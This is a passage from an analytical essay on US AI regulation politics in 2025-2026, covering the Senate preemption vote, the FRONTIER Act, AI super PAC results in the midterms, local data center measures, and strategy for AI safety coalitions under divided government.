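Voters who want compromise also tend to be the ones paying less attention. Daniller and colleagues found that 58% of people supporting Republican candidates wanted a candidate who would push hard for Republican policies, and 41% wanted one who would seek common ground. Of the first group, 30% had thought a lot about the election, compared with 15% of the second. Among the most attentive Republican voters, the share who wanted a fighter was therefore

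(0.58 × 0.30) / (0.58 × 0.30 + 0.41 × 0.15) ≈ 74%.

The same calculation for Democratic voters gives about 56%. A Republican who works with Democrats on AI will therefore hear more complaints than the national polls suggest, unless the measure also looks like a victory for Republicans.

### Politicians who will defy their leaders

Votes, bills and public opposition to party leaders are better evidence of a politician's commitment to AI safety than a speech about the dangers of AI, which carries little political risk. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, introduced an AI safety bill that the White House told state Republicans it categorically opposed. In Florida, Ron DeSantis pushed for an AI "bill of rights" despite Trump's opposition to state rules, but his proposal failed.

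Both men had something to lose if they followed their party. Preemption would take power away from governors and state legislators, whatever they think about AI. That makes state officials natural allies against it, but they may not also want strict rules. In the 2022 and 2023 surveys of local officials, Republicans were less supportive of regulation than Democrats, even though Republican voters were then more worried than Democratic voters. Support among a politician's voters is therefore a reason to ask for the politician's vote, but it doesn't reliably predict how the politician will vote.

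### The 99 to 1 vote

In 2025, Republicans included a 10-year ban on state AI laws in Trump's tax and spending bill. States that regulated AI would have lost access to $500 million in federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, which looks like near-unanimous support for regulating AI.

The ban's opponents had different reasons. Democrats did not want to lose state protections without federal ones to replace them. Eichen and colleagues report that 17 Republican governors also publicly opposed the ban, along with state legislators and attorneys general from both parties. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, said the ban would upend her state's laws and leave musicians and children unprotected. She had briefly agreed with Ted Cruz, the Republican senator behind the ban, on a five-year version with exemptions, then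 withdrew her support.

Her withdrawal left Cruz without enough votes. Other Republicans had little reason to defend an unpopular measure that was going to fail, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, was the only senator who voted to keep it. Far fewer than 99 senators would therefore have fought the ban if it had still had a chance.

The vote also required less agreement than a new law would, because senators can block a measure without agreeing on what a law should contain. Blackburn objected to preemption without a federal law, telling the Senate that states had to be able to act "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation". She later released her own national AI bill.

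Supporters of preemption kept trying, but Toscano and Stone report that Republican leaders twice failed to attach it to bills that Congress had to pass. In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, Trump also told officials to propose a "minimally burdensome" national policy to Congress.

In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan produced a draft AI bill. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would stop states from enforcing laws on AI development for three years and, in return, require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. House Democrats rejected the draft within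 hours.

Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reports that the sponsors then took the rules for advanced AI out of the larger package and introduced them in July as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require independent audits, reports of serious incidents and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists Trahan among the bill's five original cosponsors.

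Separating the bill from the larger package was sensible, because a representative could then support audits without accepting everything else. But the sponsors still presented uniform national standards as a way to avoid a patchwork of state laws, so the dispute over preemption remained. Many Democrats also preferred to wait and see whether they would win in November, since even politicians who like a measure may refuse to vote for it if they expect a better deal in a few months.

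### Money and candidates in the 2026 midterms

Groups on different sides of AI policy spent heavily in the midterms through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but are not allowed to coordinate with candidates. Gage puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million, of which groups that favor stricter rules spent $44.4 million and the industry's allies spent $27.9 million. The results were therefore not a victory over a better-funded opponent, at least if crypto money is left out.

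Public First, a network that wants binding rules for advanced AI, received $40 million from Anthropic for its nonprofit arm and supported candidates of both parties. Leading the Future, whose funders include OpenAI's president and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants one federal law to replace state rules. Two populist groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, campaigned against politicians they considered industry allies. The table lists the main general-election results in Gage's guide.

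| Group | Candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | Supported 4 Democrats | All 4 won |
| Public First | Supported 5 Republicans | 1 won |
| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | Opposed 9 Republicans and 1 Democrat | All 10 lost |
| Leading the Future, competitive races | Supported 3 Republicans | All 3 lost |

The two populist groups reportedly have 11 wins out of 11. That total counts Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, twice because both groups opposed him, so they targeted ten different candidates.

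We can learn little about AI from these results because Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Including Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat whom Leading the Future supported, there were 21 different candidates. Someone could have predicted 19 of their results without knowing anything about AI policy, by guessing that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose. In the other two races, Pete Ricketts, the Republican senator from Nebraska whom Public First supported, won, and Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed, lost.

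Even Ricketts is a doubtful success for Public First. White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the crypto industry spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent, the independent Dan Osborn. Gomez's defeat is harder to attribute to a Democratic wave, but a single race is limited evidence.

The race in Florida's 25th district comes closest to separating the effect of party from that of AI policy. Public First supported the Republican, Scott Singer, and the industry's super PAC, Leading the Future, supported the Democrat, Moskowitz. Moskowitz won, as a Democrat would be expected to in a year that favored Democrats. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, quotes Public First calling the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". By the same reasoning, the election also set back Public First's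 hope of electing Republicans who favor regulation.

A group can also improve its record by choosing easy races. White gives the example of Fairshake, the crypto industry's largest super PAC network, which advertised a success rate of about 92%. It won all 74 races where its candidate was favored, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. An earlier count by White, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Many of those losers were also Republicans, so the wave may explain some of these losses too.

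Primaries avoid that problem because the candidates belong to the same party. Alex Bores, a Democrat who had championed AI regulation in the New York legislature, lost his 2026 bid for Congress after Leading the Future spent millions against him. The money may not have decided the race, but his defeat is a reason not to conclude from the November results that politicians no longer need to fear the industry.

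A better test would compare similar districts. Suppose Republicans without Public First's support did 8 points worse than in 2024, while those with its support in closely matched districts did only 5 points worse. The 3-point difference would be weak evidence that the support helped, because Public First chose whom to support and may have picked stronger candidates.

### Forty of 41 data center measures

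Voters were clearer about data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI. They went against the industry on all but one of 41 local measures, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. Ohio had 21 of the measures, and some towns there banned data centers outright, while others banned those using more than 25 megawatts of power.

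The Democratic wave is a less convincing explanation here. Data center measures have no party label, and towns such as Piqua and Upper Sandusky are in counties that Trump carried easily. People who voted for Republican candidates must have voted for some of these restrictions. But the towns that held votes were probably those where opponents had already organized, so the 40 results don't show how a random American town would vote.

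They are also weak evidence of belief in AI safety research. Voters complained about water, electricity, land and noise, and a person who thinks AI is useless could object to a data center for any of those reasons. If the developer built the data center in the next county instead, the restriction would solve the town's problem without making any AI model safer.

### Where Sanders and Bannon part

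On September 15, 2026, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, along with progressives and AI safety advocates. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, organized the event. In March, the institute had published 33 principles, including that humans must remain in charge of AI (NPR, *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage*, 2026). Both men attacked the power of the technology industry and demanded tougher limits on AI, according to Curi's *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (2026).

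Sanders and Bannon disagreed sharply about China. Sanders called on Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party, starting with chips and other American technology, before turning to rules at home. A treaty would require China's cooperation and probably inspections on both sides, while a quarantine would end most of the contact that could lead to a treaty. Bannon presented the quarantine as a goal in itself, though a chip ban could arguably be used to force China to negotiate.

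The coalition can avoid this disagreement on some measures. A law requiring companies to report serious incidents would neither commit the country to a treaty nor help China catch up. The superintelligence ban that Sanders and Greg Casar were preparing would raise the disagreement. If American companies have to stop, voters will ask whether Chinese companies will stop too, and Sanders's supporters and Bannon's would answer differently. Casar told the assembly that Congress should ban AI systems "too powerful for humans to control". Even people who agree with him would have to decide who measures a system's power and what happens abroad.

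In *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, Janssen (2026) found House members divided over how to regulate AI and saw no clear path from the shared alarm to action. A practical way to test a coalition is to write down the exact measure, then ask each group whether it would still support the measure if the other group got the credit, and what else it would demand before voting for it. Groups can agree on general principles about human control without answering those questions.

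### Bipartisanship, one party or a populist movement

People who want stricter AI rules disagree about whether to keep the issue bipartisan. Those in favor usually argue that laws need votes from both parties and have to survive the next change of government. Climate change became partisan even though it threatens everyone, so they think AI will too unless somebody works to prevent it. They would recruit advocates in both parties and stay out of unrelated arguments. If a researcher who warns that AI could kill everyone also argues about housing policy, people who disagree about housing have a reason to stop listening.

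Critics reply that bipartisanship gives the most reluctant partner a veto. Republicans might demand preemption in return for their votes, or support only rules that companies already follow. Campaigners also can't keep an issue bipartisan by themselves. Trump called AI risks a hoax while several prominent Republicans were calling for limits, and researchers couldn't have prevented that by being more disciplined.

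Others would let one party, in practice the Democrats, make the issue its own. A party that campaigns on AI can hold hearings, bring bills to a vote and punish members who break ranks. Since 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI in July, a party with a clear position might gain supporters. The Democrats' left wing is already suspicious of corporate power, and some safety advocates believe that working closely with AI companies has made their movement too trusting.

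Republicans may treat AI safety as a Democratic cause and repeal the rules when they return to power. Democrats also disagree about AI. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, sees no single Democratic mandate on it, and the party gained Senate seats in states as different as Maine, Kansas and Texas. Many people on the left care most about harms that AI already causes, and some doubt that it will ever be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. A Democratic law might therefore focus on jobs and chatbots and leave out the most dangerous models.

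Joining a wider populist movement would bring in people of both parties who resent the power of technology companies. The data center votes show that such a movement can win, including in Republican towns, and it gives people a way to act locally while Congress is stuck. It could also make AI a more important issue to people who don't read the results of tests on AI models.

But the movement's goals could conflict with those of AI safety groups. Guardrails Alliance told reporters it aimed "to make AI money politically toxic". Public First depends on Anthropic's money, so it would suffer if that campaign succeeded. Guardrails Alliance itself takes donations from people who work in the AI industry. Safety groups would also face pressure to endorse claims about water or unemployment that their research doesn't support.

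Separate organizations can follow all of these strategies at once, but voters won't always tell the organizations apart. A Republican who sees an AI safety group campaigning against Republican senators may not notice that a different group supported Ricketts.

### Divided government from January 2027

While Trump is still president, a Democratic Congress helps the one-party strategy most through investigations, because a majority can call hearings and issue subpoenas without Republican votes. Democratic Senator Ed Markey said technology executives would need to "plant new forests" to supply the paper for all the subpoenas. Investigators could obtain test results and incident records companies have kept private, which would give people in both parties more evidence to judge.

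Passing laws will be harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, a tactic for delaying a vote indefinitely. If Trump vetoes a bill, Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each house to override him. The seven gains that Franzen lists would give Democrats 54 Senate seats, counting the independents who sit with them. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought they might reach 56.

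| Step in the Senate | Votes needed | Republicans needed with 54 Democrats | Republicans needed with 56 Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| End a filibuster | 60 | 6 | 4 |
| Override a veto | 67 | 13 | 11 |

Overriding a veto in the House takes 290 votes if everyone is present. Even with 261 seats, the highest total Hashim considered possible, Democrats would need 29 Republicans. A bill therefore needs either a handful of Republican senators and Trump's signature, or many more Republicans willing to vote against him.

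Hashim expects Republicans to defy Trump more often after their defeat. He predicts a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. That may be too optimistic, because the Republicans who kept their seats mostly represent places where Trump is popular, and they have more to fear from a primary challenger than from a Democrat. But if Toscano and Stone's red-state result is right, these Republicans could oppose Trump on preemption without upsetting their voters.

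Preemption is also the most obvious thing for Trump to ask for in return for his signature. Advocates of a bipartisan law will have to decide how much state authority they would give up and what they would want in return. A narrow version might only stop states from setting their own testing rules for advanced models, leaving them free to protect children or restrict data centers. A broad version would probably lose the support of Democrats, state officials and many populists.

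Independent audits look like the best place to start. Companies have already promised outside audits in their accord with Trump, which left room for later legislation, and the FRONTIER Act would require such audits. Trump could present a law as completing his agreement, while Democrats could say they had made a voluntary promise binding. The hardest part would be agreeing on how independent the auditors must be.

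Populists have less need to wait for federal action. Democrats won the governorships of Georgia and Texas, which Hashim expects to lead to tighter limits on data centers, and towns can still hold their own votes. A Democratic Congress is unlikely to cancel state AI laws without strong federal rules in exchange, so states are freer to act than in 2025. But Trump's order to sue them is still in force, and a state that passes a strict AI law may have to defend it in court.
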